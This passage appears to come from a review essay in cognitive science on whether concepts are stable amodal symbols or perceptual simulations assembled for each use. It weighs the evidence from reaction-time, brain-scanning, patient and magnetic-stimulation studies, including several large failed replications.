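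Barsalou, too, combines the two. In his theory, a simulator is a lasting body of perceptual records that can produce "limitless" simulations, which are partial re-enactments that each suit one occasion.

Both camps often argue against a position their opponents don't hold. Machery accepts that the information people bring to a task can vary. Casasanto and Lupyan describe using a concept as activating a network of stored information, so they don't believe that people start from nothing. All three accept that something lasts in memory and that people use it differently on different occasions. They disagree about whether part of the store comes to mind by default, which is a question for experiments. They also disagree about whether to call the store or the temporary construction a "concept", which is mostly a choice of words.

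Hernández-Conde would keep both uses by distinguishing a stored concept from an instantiated one, the version a person applies on a given occasion. Hernández-Conde draws this distinction because Casasanto and Lupyan, on this view, say too little about what memory must contain for people to build a concept. The proposal is that memory contains a prototype with a fixed location in a space of similarities. Context can change the outcome without moving the prototype, for example by changing how much each dimension counts.

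Suppose a large, deep vessel differs from the stored prototype of a cup by 1 unit in shape and 3 in size, and from the prototype of a bowl by 3 in shape and 1 in size. Someone tidying a shelf by shape might give shape a weight of 0.8 and size a weight of 0.2. The weighted distances are then

cup: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

bowl: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6

and she puts the vessel with the cups. If she is looking for something to serve soup in, and size matters more, the weights might be the other way round. The distances swap, and she treats it as a bowl. Her stored knowledge of cups and bowls is the same in both cases.

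Yee and Thompson-Schill (2016), in *Putting concepts into context*, doubt that anyone can separate a concept from its context. They review effects of context over periods from a fraction of a second to a lifetime. For instance, the action of using a kitchen timer is more readily available to people who see the timer beside a bubbling pot than to people who see it in a drawer, where picking it up is more obvious. Yee and Thompson-Schill concede that context might only change which parts of a fixed concept become active. They prefer a changing concept because they think a fixed one is hard to reconcile with learning.

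A concept can be stable for an afternoon and still change over ten years. A cook who learns a new way to cut lemons can add to what she knows about them without rebuilding the rest each time she picks one up. Learning rules out only the view that concepts never change, which hardly anyone defends.

### Testing for default knowledge

Machery proposes an experiment to test whether people build a concept for each use. Most people would agree that a cheetah can outrun a man, although this is false of a day-old cheetah or one with arthritis. If people build a suitable idea of a cheetah for each sentence, they should also accept that a man can outrun a cheetah, by thinking of an old one with three legs. Machery predicts that under time pressure they will reject this second claim, because the ordinary fast cheetah comes to mind first.

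They would probably reject it, but Casasanto and Lupyan could predict that too. Both sentences contain "cheetah" and "outrun", and those words together are a strong cue to think about speed. A person who builds her idea of a cheetah from such cues would imagine a fast one both times.

A better test would avoid mentioning the property, and one experiment that Yee and Thompson-Schill describe comes close. Lemons and daffodils are both yellow, so if people always think of yellow when they read "lemon", they should then recognise the word "daffodil" a little faster. Ordinarily they don't, but they do if they have just done an unrelated task that draws attention to colour, such as naming the colours in which words are printed. Truman and Kutas report a similar effect for "emerald" and "cucumber" when the colour task came first, but not when it came afterwards.

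Yellow is a very strong candidate for default knowledge of lemons, so this result is a problem for Machery. He could still be right, because "lemon" may activate yellow too weakly to speed up the next word. But if researchers can explain every failure this way, or reclassify the property as background knowledge after the fact, they can't refute the claim that some knowledge comes to mind by default. To test it, they would need to decide in advance which properties belong to the default, perhaps those that people list first. They could then look for the same indirect effect in many contexts, including some where the property is useless or false. For skunks, they might check whether people recognise "rotten egg" faster after reading about a skunk whose scent glands a vet has removed.

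Such tests could never prove that people retrieve a property in *every* context, though a single clear failure would count against that claim. Truman and Kutas suggest asking how likely each piece of information is to become active, and how strongly. "By default" would then mean something like "strongly, in most contexts", so skunks' smell might qualify while lemons' colour did not. This definition gives up a sharp boundary between a concept and background knowledge, but researchers could measure whether a property meets it.

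### Is it the same simulator?

In Barsalou's theory, a simulator lasts while its contents change, which makes it hard to explain why it remains the same simulator. A person who sits in an unfamiliar kind of chair adds new records to her simulator for chairs. Yee and Thompson-Schill go further, holding that a concept changes slightly each time someone retrieves it. After twenty years, her simulator may contain little of what it began with. Saying that it is the same simulator because it still produces simulations of chairs only restates, in the theory's terms, that she still thinks about chairs.

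A concept's history better explains how it can change and still be the same concept. A doctor's file on a patient can grow from one page to two hundred and remain the same file because the doctor adds new notes to the old ones at each visit. In Barsalou's theory, memories of the same thing collect around a common frame, which consists of perceptual records rather than amodal symbols and could work similarly. What a person already knows about chairs determines whether she files a new experience under chairs, and that new record then affects where she files the next one. Hernández-Conde also uses the idea of a mental file to explain how a stored concept can gather new information. A person who has seen one cheap plastic chair crack in the frost can expect the same of another because her experiences of both are in the same file.

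An amodal theorist needs the same sort of history. The symbol CHAIR can stay exactly the same while the facts attached to it change, which the theorist might consider simpler, but the symbol is no more informative than the name on a folder. The person still has to attach the right experiences to it.

We can't predict from a concept's history how similar two uses of it will be. A child may at first classify stools and low tables as chairs and later stop doing so. Judged by its history, her concept is the same one, although she now applies it differently. To predict a figure such as 0.80, the theory would have to specify which records a given situation retrieves and how many of them are retrieved again on another occasion. Barsalou himself says researchers still need computational models of how people construct ad hoc categories.

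Two people have no shared mental file, so continuity of this kind can't explain how they share a concept. Machery doubts that psychology needs a rule for deciding when two people share one. Casasanto and Lupyan accept that all communication is merely "good enough". That is usually sufficient for someone to understand a request to bring another chair in from the next room.

### Format and stability are separate questions

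A theorist can combine either format with either view of stability:

| Format | Much the same on each occasion | Assembled to suit the occasion |
|---|---|---|
| Amodal | A list of the features of cups, which a person always retrieves whole | A network of facts about cups, in which the situation determines which facts become active |
| Perceptual | One stored view of a cup, which a person always re-enacts whole | Records of many experiences with cups, from which a person re-enacts the parts that suit the situation |

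Barsalou has defended both amodal and perceptual accounts of how concepts are assembled for each use. His 1983 paper explained ad hoc categories with a network of concepts and properties joined by labels such as "has" and "is an instance of". Some properties became active on every occasion and others only in relevant contexts. In 1999 he counted semantic networks among the amodal systems he wanted to replace, and proposed simulators, which explain the same flexibility in a perceptual format. Because both formats can explain why a concept varies between uses, that variation is not evidence for either one.

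Yee and Thompson-Schill connect the two questions by pointing out that, on perceptual theories, different brain areas hold different features of a lemon, so some features can be more active than others. This is a good reason to think that a perceptual concept could be flexible, but some features could also be more active than others in a network of amodal symbols.

Kosslyn's 1980 theory of imagery doesn't fit in any one row of the table, because it used different formats for long-term and working memory. In the computer model he developed with Steven Shwartz, long-term memory contained two kinds of files. Some listed facts, such as the parts of a car and where each one attaches. Others held coordinates for drawing the parts. To form an image, the program used the files to fill in cells on a grid, and the pattern faded unless the program refreshed it. Barsalou described Kosslyn's permanent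 records as amodal, presumably because a list of coordinates doesn't look like the car it describes.

In Kosslyn's theory, a person could keep the same files for years and use them to produce a different image each time, larger or smaller, or more or less detailed. In Barsalou's theory, a lasting simulator similarly produces different simulations, but the simulator and its simulations are both perceptual.

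## Do behavioural experiments show that people re-enact perception?

If thinking about a lemon partly re-enacts seeing and tasting one, thinking should share some of the quirks of perception. Psychologists who favour the perceptual view have looked for these quirks mainly by timing people's answers to easy questions. Most of the differences they report in response time are under a tenth of a second, so it is important to know whether other laboratories can replicate them and whether an amodal system could also produce them.

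### Switching between the senses

People take longer to respond to a signal when the previous one came through a different sense. Charles Spence and colleagues showed this in 2000 by asking people only whether lights, tones and touches on the finger came from the left or the right. In *Verifying Different Modality Properties for Concepts Produces Switching Costs* (2003), Pecher, Zeelenberg and Barsalou looked for the same delay in people who were only reading words.

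Sixty-four students read statements such as "blender can be loud" and pressed a key to mark each one true or false. Without telling them, the experimenters had paired some of the statements, so that "blender can be loud" came straight after either "leaves can be rustling", which is also about sound, or "cranberries can be tart". On the perceptual view, a student who has just re-enacted a taste should need extra time to switch to a different brain system and re-enact a sound. On a simple amodal view, tartness and loudness are symbols in a single store, so the sense involved in the previous statement should make no difference. The students answered more slowly when the sense changed, by 29 milliseconds when the whole statement appeared at once and by 20 when the name of the thing appeared first. A typical answer took about a second.

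An amodal theorist can reply that symbols for sounds are linked, so "rustling" makes "loud" easier to retrieve. Pecher and colleagues tested this on another 88 students, using strongly associated properties, such as "sheet can be spotless" followed by "air can be clean". If links between symbols caused the delay in switching between senses, these much stronger links should have sped up the second answer considerably. The association changed response times by 1 millisecond, while switching between senses added 41 milliseconds in the same experiment.

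This was a sensible control, although the difference between the two effects fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). The slowdown after a switch also varied from one sense to another. In three of four runs of the basic design, people judged properties of touch slightly *faster* after a switch. Pecher and colleagues attributed this to noisy data and the small number of items for each sense.

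Other researchers have since found an overall switching cost in several languages. Wentura, Shi and Degner (2024), in *Examining modal and amodal language processing in proficient bilinguals*, tested 79 students who spoke both French and German, and found that switching slowed them by an average of 31 milliseconds in their first language and 21 in their second. But the effect was clear only in French. Native French speakers slowed down by 49 milliseconds when reading French, native German speakers slowed down by only 15 when reading German, and native French speakers reading German did not reliably slow down. Wentura and colleagues also noticed that the average effect was about twice as large in four studies of Romance languages as in four of Germanic ones. The studies differed in other ways too, so this may be a coincidence. If it isn't, proponents of the perceptual view need to explain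 it, since there is no obvious reason why reading French should involve more re-enactment than reading German.

### Checking and listing properties

In a task like this, if all the false statements pair unrelated words, as in "oven can be furry", people can do well without thinking about ovens by answering "true" whenever the two words seem to go together. In a 2004 study by Karen Solomon and Barsalou, people checked whether things had certain parts, such as whether a pony has a mane. The false items paired unrelated words for some people and associated words for others. When the false items used unrelated words, the association between the words was a good guide to how quickly people answered. When they used associated words, that shortcut no longer worked, and perceptual measures such as the size of the part predicted the times better.

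Solomon and Barsalou's result supports the perceptual view but also limits it, because people apparently don't need to simulate a pony when word association is enough. This is why Pecher and colleagues included false statements such as "oven can be baked" in their own experiments.

In another task, people list the properties of a thing. Ling-ling Wu and Barsalou reported in 2009 that people mention internal properties, such as red flesh and seeds, more often when asked about a half watermelon than when asked about a watermelon. They had predicted this because someone who simulates looking at a whole watermelon sees only the rind. In a simple amodal system, the symbol for seeds is part of the watermelon concept in both cases, and adding a symbol for "half" gives no reason to retrieve the seeds symbol more often. People responded the same way to unfamiliar combinations such as "glass car",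 so they probably weren't just repeating descriptions they had heard.

An amodal system could still produce this result by reasoning that cutting a fruit exposes its inside. But it would need many such rules, since rolling up a lawn exposes the roots while rolling up a poster may hide the picture, so the perceptual explanation is simpler here. However, listing properties takes several seconds, which is long enough to picture a watermelon on purpose. Wu and Barsalou found that people asked to form images produced much the same lists as people given no such instruction. The second group may have simulated the objects unconsciously, or they may also have decided to picture them.

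### Matching a picture to a sentence

Barsalou suggested that people who read about a pencil in a cup should represent it as vertical, and a pencil in a drawer as horizontal. *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (Zwaan and Pecher, 2012) recounts how a graduate student, Rob Stanfield, thought of a way to test this. People read a sentence, then saw a picture and said whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object. After reading about someone hammering a nail into a wall, for example, they might see a horizontal nail or a vertical one. The answer is "yes" in both cases, but if readers simulate the scene, they should recognise the horizontal nail faster. An amodal description that records only that the nail went into the wall does not specify its orientation, so it should fit both pictures equally well.

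Stanfield and Rolf Zwaan published the orientation experiment in 2001, and the following year Zwaan, Stanfield and Richard Yaxley tested shape. After the sentence "The eagle was in the sky", people saw a picture of an eagle with its wings spread or folded. Louise Connell later tested colour, for instance by showing a picture of a red or brown steak after a sentence about a steak in a butcher's window. Zwaan and Pecher then repeated all three kinds of experiment twice over the internet, with 152 to 176 people each time. The table shows how much faster people responded to matching pictures than to mismatching ones.

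| What the sentence implied | Original studies | Online replications |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 44 ms faster | 33 and 38 ms faster |
| Shape | 64 ms faster | 57 and 70 ms faster |
| Colour | 138 and 154 ms *slower* | 85 and 157 ms faster |

Both replications provided strong evidence for an effect of shape, with odds of at least 50 to 1 in its favour. The evidence for an effect of orientation was good only when the two replications were combined. The data from the first replication alone were about as probable without an effect as with one.

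The results for colour reveal a weakness in the theory. Connell found that people were slower when the colour matched, and explained this as a sign of simulation because colour is a less stable property than shape. Zwaan and Pecher found that people were faster, and also took this as evidence of simulation. Since the theory can explain both results, it didn't really predict either. More recent evidence supports Zwaan and Pecher's finding. *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers* (Van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for matching colours in both groups.

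A much larger study has since found no compelling evidence that people respond faster when the orientation matches. Earlier studies had found this effect in English and German but not in Dutch, and one suggested reason was that some experimenters had not checked whether people were reading the sentences properly. Chen, Szabelska and colleagues therefore included a memory question after every three to eight pictures in their plan for the new study, *Investigating Object Orientation Effects Across 14 Languages*. They estimated that detecting an effect as small as the one Zwaan and Pecher found would take about 620 people. The finished study, reported by Chen, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages*, had nearly 4,000.

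The pandemic had forced the team to collect some data online. Before the main analysis, Chen (2021) noted in *Meta Project of Orientation Effects* that the laboratory data showed a weak trend towards the expected effect, while the online data trended the other way. Online testing can't be the whole explanation, since Zwaan and Pecher found their effect online.

The preprint that Chen, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) posted under the same title concluded that "the results did not support current mental simulation theories", but the abstract of the published article omits this sentence. The conclusion was fair about orientation, since Barsalou himself had proposed the pencil as an example of what his theory predicts. He could reply that simulations are only partial and may omit an object's orientation, much as he says neurons can detect a line without registering its orientation. That would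 reconcile his theory with the results, but it would also mean that his example was never a firm prediction.

The shape effect has held up much better, including in Dutch, German, Croatian and Chinese, and researchers have begun using it to study longer passages. In *How are mental simulations updated across sentences?*, for example, the text implied first one shape for an object and then another, and the later shape was more active when the picture appeared. Hoeben Mannaert, Dijkstra and Zwaan (2020), in *Object combination in mental simulations*, showed students sentences about animals using tools, followed by cartoons of an animal holding a tool. The students responded fastest when both the animal and the tool matched the sentence, even though they only had to check one. This suggests that readers combine the two objects into one representation, but that representation could just as well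 be amodal, since the sentences named both objects.

### Moving towards and away from the body

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak published what became the best known evidence that people use the motor system to understand sentences. People judged whether sentences made sense, and answered by moving a hand either towards their body or away from it. They began moving sooner when the movement matched the direction of the action in the sentence. For example, they were quicker to move towards the body after "Art handed you the pen", and away from it after "You handed Art the pen". Glenberg and Kaschak called this the *action-sentence compatibility effect*. In the two main experiments it was 155 and 170 milliseconds, or about 9 per cent of the response time. On the perceptual view, someone who simulates receiving a pen has already begun to prepare a movement towards herself. Amodal theories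 did not predict the effect, though they could explain it afterwards by supposing that activation spreads from an amodal concept to the motor system.

Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a team that tried to repeat the finding. *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports results from 1,278 people in 18 laboratories. The team published its methods and predictions in advance, and decided that any effect below 50 milliseconds would be too small to support the theory. Participants heard each sentence through headphones while holding down a key, which they released to respond.

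The direction of the movement made practically no difference to how quickly native English speakers let go, and none of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect. When participants heard about an action towards them, they took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to let go if they had to move towards the body and 1,929 if they had to move away. For sentences about actions away from them, the times were 1,941 and 1,942.

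The team used a later version of the task, in which people listen to the sentences instead of reading them. The original version doesn't seem to work better, since Megan Papesh had already reported eight failures in nine experiments, including two that followed the original procedure closely. Morey and colleagues accept that their result weakens confidence in similar experiments, such as those in which people answer by turning a hand to the left or right. But they rightly point out that it has no clear implications for quite different tasks, such as one in which people learn to make particular hand postures, or for recordings of brain activity. Still, they also suspect that small sets of sentences helped to make the effect unreliable, and experiments on similar effects tend to use small sets too.

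### Can patterns in language explain the results?

The effects that have held up best are the delay when people switch between senses and the advantages for matching shape and colour, but these may not come from simulation. Words for sounds may tend to occur near each other, so someone who has just read "rustling" could be quicker to confirm "loud" because of her experience with language. Pecher and colleagues thought their control experiment had excluded this explanation, but Louwerse and Connell (2011) disagree in *A Taste of Words*. The experiment used records of people's word associations, which are unlikely to capture the more complicated ways words cluster in ordinary use.

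Louwerse and Connell counted how often 423 adjectives occurred within a few words of one another in a trillion-word collection of text. From these counts alone, a statistical analysis sorted the adjectives into three groups, which corresponded roughly to hearing, to sight and touch together, and to smell and taste together. It correctly classified 84 per cent of the words for sounds, 74 per cent of those for smells and tastes, and 67 per cent of those for sight and touch. It could not separate sight from touch or smell from taste, distinctions that people make easily.

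This weakness allowed them to compare the two explanations. Going from "marble can be cool" to "moth can be speckled" means switching from touch to sight, which should take extra time on the perceptual view. But the word counts do not separate touch from sight, so the switch should take no extra time if people rely on patterns in language. Louwerse and Connell reanalysed responses from 24 people, dividing the responses into fast, medium and slow. Among the fast responses, switching between the three word groups added 11 milliseconds, and switching between the five senses had no reliable effect. Among the slow ones, switching between senses added 39 milliseconds, and switching between word groups had no reliable effect. Louwerse and Connell conclude that people first use rough patterns in language, and simulate perception if they take longer to answer.

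This would fit Solomon and Barsalou's finding that people use word association when they can, but the evidence is weak. By the usual two-sided test, the p values for the two key results would be about 0.08 and 0.06, so neither would be significant. Sorting responses by speed and then analysing their speed is also risky. The word counts are more convincing than the experiment. They show that language contains enough information to produce at least part of the switching cost in any task that uses only words.

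Experimenters can get round this problem by replacing some of the words with things to see, hear or feel. Louwerse and Connell describe a 2008 study in which Saskia van Dantzig and colleagues had people detect a signal, such as a flash of light, and then judge a statement, such as "broccoli can be green". People were still slower when the signal and the statement involved different senses. A flash isn't a word, so patterns in which words occur together can't easily explain this. The result shows that reading about a colour engages something connected with vision, but this might only be attention. A person could store the fact that green is a colour in an amodal code, and turn her attention to sight for that reason.

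Word association could also explain some of the results with pictures, since "sky" might bring flying to mind whatever the rest of the sentence is about. *Sentence-based mental simulations* tested this with sentences such as "The egg was in the fridge as Mary ate". "Fridge" suggests an egg in its shell and "ate" suggests a peeled one, so the individual words should favour neither picture. Only the whole sentence makes clear that the egg is intact. People were faster when the picture fitted the sentence's meaning, so they must have done more than associate words.

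### Do people understand first and form an image afterwards?

An amodal system can also work out that the egg is in its shell. It could add a symbol for this to its description of the scene, translate the picture into the same code, and find a match faster if the picture shows an intact egg. Zwaan and Pecher say that amodal theories would not predict such inferences, or would need cumbersome logic to produce them. That may be true of the theories that existed in 2001, but an amodal code does not rule the inferences out. An advantage for matching pictures therefore shows that readers infer the shapes of things, but not which format they use to represent them.

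Readers might also understand a sentence in an amodal code and then form an image of the scene, perhaps because the experimenter keeps showing them pictures. There is some evidence that they aren't just responding to the demands of the task. In the earlier colour experiments, people could have noticed that a colour match was a clue to the right answer. Van Zuijlen and colleagues removed this clue by adding pictures that matched the colour but required a "no", and the advantage remained.

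Other experiments put a delay between the sentences and the pictures. Zwaan and Pecher describe one study in which people recognised matching pictures more accurately even 45 minutes after reading the sentences. In another, people saw the pictures first and read the sentences 20 minutes later, in what they thought was an unrelated experiment, and they looked longer at sentences that did not fit the orientation they had seen. In *Verifying Visual Properties in Sentence Verification Facilitates Picture Recognition Memory*, Pecher, Zanolie and Zeelenberg (2007) found that people recognised a picture of an apple better if they had earlier judged whether apples can be shiny, rather than whether they can be tart.

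These delays make it unlikely that people were preparing for a picture after each sentence. But people may still have deliberately formed images as they read, since a deliberate image of an apple would also help someone recognise the picture later. In the 18-language study, people's scores on a mental rotation test did not predict their orientation effect, but this is weak evidence against deliberate imagery because there was hardly any effect to predict.

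A better test is to keep the visual system busy while people use what they know. If the knowledge that lemons are yellow is partly visual, this should make it harder to use. If the knowledge is amodal and any image comes afterwards, people should answer just as well. In 2008, Nicolas Vermeulen and colleagues had people judge statements about the properties of things while holding something in memory, such as a picture. According to Louwerse and Connell, remembering pictures interfered with judging visual properties, such as whether a lemon can be yellow. This is harder to explain with a purely amodal theory than any of the results with matching pictures, and word patterns don't explain it either.

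Markus Ostarek and colleagues applied the same idea to the shape effect in 2019 and got a very different result. People listened to sentences while looking either at a blank screen or at visual noise that strongly disrupts basic visual processing. If they were using the visual system to simulate an eagle's wings, the noise should have reduced the advantage for matching pictures, but it made no difference. The advantage disappeared only when the interference targeted the processing of meaning. Ostarek and colleagues also tried noise aimed at higher-level vision, and it had very little effect. This weakens the objection that people re-enact shapes in higher visual areas, which the first kind of noise may not have disrupted. Perhaps people use the visual system to check whether lemons are yellow but hardly need it to understand that an eagle is in the sky.

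## Is sensory and motor brain activity part of the concept?

Brain scans are a more direct way than timing people's answers to find out whether they use the visual or motor system to understand a word. Many laboratories have reported that reading about an action or a colour produces activity in or near the brain areas that people use to act or see. Defenders of amodal symbols mostly accept these findings, but they say the activity may only be a result of understanding the word, much as someone's mouth may water after she reads about lemons.

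### Lick, pick and kick

The best-known result comes from *Somatotopic Representation of Action Words in Human Motor and Premotor Cortex* (Hauk, Johnsrude and Pulvermüller, 2004). The motor cortex, which controls movement, contains a rough map of the body, with the area for the feet near the top of the brain, the hands further down the side, and the face lower still. The premotor cortex next to it, which helps to plan movements, has a similar map. If people understand "kick" by partly re-enacting a kick, the word should activate a different part of these maps from "pick" or "lick".

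Fourteen people silently read 50 words each for actions of the face, arms and legs while a scanner recorded changes in blood flow in their brains. In other scans they moved the tongue, a finger or a foot. The three kinds of words activated different areas, roughly in the order of the brain's map of the body. The activity for arm words partly overlapped with that for finger movements, and the activity for leg words partly overlapped with that for foot movements. Face words activated an area next to the one for tongue movements, but the two did not overlap. Hauk and colleagues suggest this is because many of the face words, such as "bite" and "chew", involve the jaw or the whole head.

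Fourteen is a small sample, and one of the main statistical tests was biased. Hauk and colleagues used the same scans to select areas activated by one kind of word and to test whether those areas responded more strongly to that kind of word than to others. If an area responded strongly to arm words by chance, they would probably have selected it, and it would then have seemed to respond more strongly to arm words in the test.

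Reviewers disagree about how well later studies support the finding. Casasanto (2022), in *Embodied Semantics*, writes that several studies have replicated and extended it. Caramazza, Anzellotti and colleagues (2014), in *Embodied Cognition and Mirror Neurons*, cite Postle and colleagues (2008), who looked for the overlap more rigorously and found no reliable body map for action words. They also cite a 2013 meta-analysis by Watson and colleagues, who found no support for a significant role of motor and premotor areas in processing action concepts.

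### Specific, automatic and fast

In *Brain mechanisms linking language and action*, Pulvermüller (2005) asks whether action words activate the motor system specifically, automatically and rapidly. These properties matter because, as in the experiments with pictures, people might understand a word first and imagine the action afterwards.

If the word "kick" activates the brain area for the feet and "pick" the area for the hands, the activity isn't just a general readiness to move. If it also appears when people have no reason to think about movement, they are probably not imagining the action on purpose. Participants in Hauk and colleagues' experiment only had to read, did not know what the study was about, and were told not to move.

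The timing of the motor activity should help to show whether it comes before or after understanding. Scans that measure blood flow can't show this because, as Casasanto explains, blood flow may peak four or five seconds after the neurons respond. Pulvermüller and his colleagues therefore recorded electrical activity from the scalp. They found that words for different parts of the body produced different activity over the motor areas after about 200 milliseconds, which seems too early for people to have deliberately formed a mental image.

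Other evidence points to a later response. In 2009 Papeo and colleagues stimulated the motor cortex at different moments while people processed action words, and measured the resulting twitch in the hand muscles. The words affected the twitch only when stimulation came about half a second after the word appeared. But even activity at 200 milliseconds could be a result of understanding, if people understand a familiar word very quickly and activity then spreads to the motor system.

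### Four routes from a word to the motor cortex

In 2008 Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza listed four ways in which reading "kick" could activate the motor cortex. The word might activate the motor system directly, with no amodal concept involved. It might activate the motor system and an amodal concept in parallel. It might activate the motor system first and reach the amodal concept through it. Or it might activate the amodal concept first, with activity then spreading to the motor system. Since the motor cortex is active in all four cases, a brain scan alone can't distinguish between them.

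Mahon and Caramazza used an analogy with picture naming to show that activity can spread from a concept to something that is not part of it. In a 2002 experiment by Ezequiel Morsella and Michele Miozzo, people had to name a green drawing that was on top of a red one. They named a bed faster when the red drawing showed a bell than when it showed something whose name sounded quite different. The sound of the word "bell" must therefore have become active, although they were trying to ignore the bell and never said its name. Nobody concludes that the sound of the word is part of what people know about bells. Mahon and Caramazza argue that, similarly, the motor activity that accompanies "kick" need not be part of what people know about kicking.

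They accept that the analogy fails in one respect. The sound of the word "bell" is connected to bells only by convention, whereas moving a leg is closely connected to kicking. In their theory, grounding by interaction, sensory and motor information enriches a concept when someone uses it, but the concept can survive without that information.

This argument shows that motor activity does not prove the perceptual view. It does not support the amodal view either, since activity might spread from an amodal concept to the motor system strongly, weakly or not at all. Casasanto is right that the simulation hypothesis predicted a body map for action words, while the traditional amodal view did not.

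In a 2007 brain-scanning study, Simmons and colleagues found that part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, was active both when people compared colours and when they checked facts such as that taxis are yellow. Caramazza and colleagues reply that a single brain area contains several populations of neurons, so the two tasks could activate the same area without using the same neurons. They add that damage to this area can impair people's knowledge of the colours of objects without affecting their colour vision. Other patients have trouble telling colours apart but still know what colours things are.

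Knowing that a banana is yellow therefore can't require the whole system for seeing yellow. Barsalou's theory requires only part of it, since he describes simulations as partial. But if people can lose a brain area and still see colours normally, activity in that area is weak evidence that knowing an object's colour involves re-enacting colour vision.

The four routes differ in what should happen when something disrupts either the motor system or the amodal concept:

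| Route from the word "kick" | If the motor system fails | If the amodal concept fails |
|---|---|---|
| To the motor system only | The person no longer understands the word | Does not apply, as there is no amodal concept |
| To both in parallel | The person can still use the amodal concept | The motor cortex still responds |
| To the motor system, then to the amodal concept | The word no longer reaches the concept | The motor cortex still responds |
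| To the amodal concept, then to the motor system | The person still understands the word | The motor cortex no longer responds |

Caramazza and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Papeo and colleagues that is relevant to the right-hand column of the table. It used *transcranial magnetic stimulation*, in which magnetic pulses through the scalp briefly change activity in the brain beneath. When the researchers disrupted an area of the left temporal lobe that represents the meanings of action verbs, the motor cortex stopped responding differently to action verbs and other verbs. This fits the last row of the table, and Caramazza and colleagues conclude that the motor activity comes from processing meaning elsewhere.

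Supporters of the perceptual view can explain the result too. In Casasanto's version, people store long-term memories in "convergence zones", which combine information from several senses. They understand a word by partly recreating the original activity in the sensory and motor areas, so disrupting a convergence zone would also silence the motor cortex. The motor activity would be part of a temporary conceptualization rather than the lasting store. To find out whether people need that activity to understand the word, researchers have to study what happens when the motor system itself isn't working properly.

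### Damage to the motor and auditory systems

People with *apraxia*, which often follows a stroke, have trouble carrying out learned actions such as combing their hair, although they are not paralysed. If people recognise a comb by re-enacting how they use it, someone with apraxia should find combs harder to recognise. In 2007 Gioia Negri and colleagues tested 37 stroke patients. Across the group, those who were worse at using objects tended to be worse at recognising them, as the perceptual view predicts. But some patients were poor at using objects and still recognised them normally.

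These individuals are more informative than the correlation, because a large stroke can damage two unrelated abilities at once. They show that people can recognise an object without being able to make the right movements. But recognition is a fairly undemanding test of a concept, since someone can recognise a comb by its teeth even if she has lost some of her knowledge about how to hold it.

Parkinson's disease, which makes movement difficult, provides some evidence for the perceptual view. People usually recognise a word faster if the same word has just appeared too briefly for them to notice it. In 2008 Véronique Boulenger and colleagues found that patients who had not taken their medication showed this benefit for nouns but hardly at all for action verbs, and that they showed it for both after taking the medication. However, the disease and its treatment affect more of the brain than the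 motor system, and verbs differ from nouns in grammar as well as meaning. Comparing action verbs such as "kick" with verbs such as "hope" would be a better test.

The evidence about sounds is more specific. In 2013 Natalie Trumpp and colleagues described a patient, J.R., with damage to the auditory association cortex, which helps people recognise sounds. J.R. had trouble with the written names of things that make characteristic sounds, such as bells, but not with the names of other things. The year before, Michael Bonner and Murray Grossman had reported that people with a progressive language disorder had particular difficulty with words associated with sounds, and that those with less grey matter in the auditory association cortex tended to do worse.

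One would expect this if knowing about bells partly consists of records of how they sound. An amodal theorist would have to suppose that the brain stores amodal facts about sounds in or near the area that recognises them. That is possible, but the perceptual explanation is simpler. Trumpp and colleagues' evidence comes from only one person, which is its main weakness.

### Stimulating the motor cortex

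Researchers can briefly disturb the motor cortex of healthy people with magnetic stimulation. In studies by Repetto and colleagues in 2013 and Vukovic and colleagues in 2017, people took longer to judge the meanings of hand-action verbs than those of other verbs after stimulation of the hand area. The perceptual view predicts this result. If motor activity only follows from understanding, disturbing it should make no difference.

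Solana and Santiago (2022), in *Does the involvement of motor cortex in embodied language comprehension stand on solid ground?*, collected 43 published studies that stimulated the motor areas of the brain with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents. Forty of them reached conclusions that favoured the perceptual view. But Solana and Santiago estimated the studies' average statistical power, the chance that a study would detect a real effect, at less than 30 per cent. At that power, most of the studies should have missed the effect even if it exists, so 40 successes are more than expected. Researchers probably published successful results more readily than unsuccessful ones, or tried several analyses and reported the ones that worked.

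Solana and Santiago (2023), in *Worse than expected*, then analysed the same studies with a method that handles differences between experiments better. They estimated that only about 20 per cent of the studies with significant results would produce significant results again if repeated exactly, with an uncertainty range of 3 to about 40 per cent. The studies averaged only about 23 participants, and 42 of the 43 were not preregistered, meaning that the researchers had not committed to a plan in advance.

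Some individual results also conflict. In 2005 Buccino and colleagues found that listening to sentences about hand actions made the hand muscles respond less to stimulation of the motor cortex, and that sentences about foot actions had the same effect on the foot muscles. When Gianelli and Dalla Volta repeated the study in 2015 with more statistical power, the hand muscles responded more and the foot muscles showed no effect. Researchers have taken opposite results as evidence of simulation, as they also did in the studies where people matched coloured pictures to sentences.

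### Remembering "kick" while drumming with the feet

People can also keep their own motor systems busy by moving. In 2013 Zubaida Shebani and Pulvermüller asked 15 people to remember four words at a time, either all for arm actions, such as "clap" and "chop", or all for leg actions, such as "hop" and "jog". Before repeating the words, people drummed a difficult rhythm as fast as they could for six seconds, with either their hands or their feet. Drumming with the hands led to more mistakes on arm words, and drumming with the feet to more on leg words. Shebani and Pulvermüller reported a very large effect of 1.25 standard deviations.

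This result was especially persuasive because each kind of movement affected a different kind of word. If drumming had only distracted people, or if one set of words had been harder, people should have done worse on the same words in both conditions. If concepts were amodal, there would be no obvious reason for moving the hands to interfere with processing "clap".

Montero-Melis, van Paridon and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for embodiment*, repeated the experiment in Swedish with 77 people, after a journal had approved their plan. They also recorded the drumming electronically to check that people were doing it. On average, participants failed to recall the following percentages of words:

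| | Arm words | Leg words |
|---|---|---|
| While drumming with the hands | 47% | 45% |
| While drumming with the feet | 47% | 43% |

On the perceptual view, arm words should have been harder in the first row and leg words in the second. Arm words were in fact slightly harder in both. The data were 91 times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did. People made more mistakes when they drummed than when they sat still, so the drumming was demanding, but it didn't matter which limbs they used. When Montero-Melis and colleagues reanalysed the data from the original 15 people, they found only very weak evidence for the effect. They conclude that the first result was probably a false positive.

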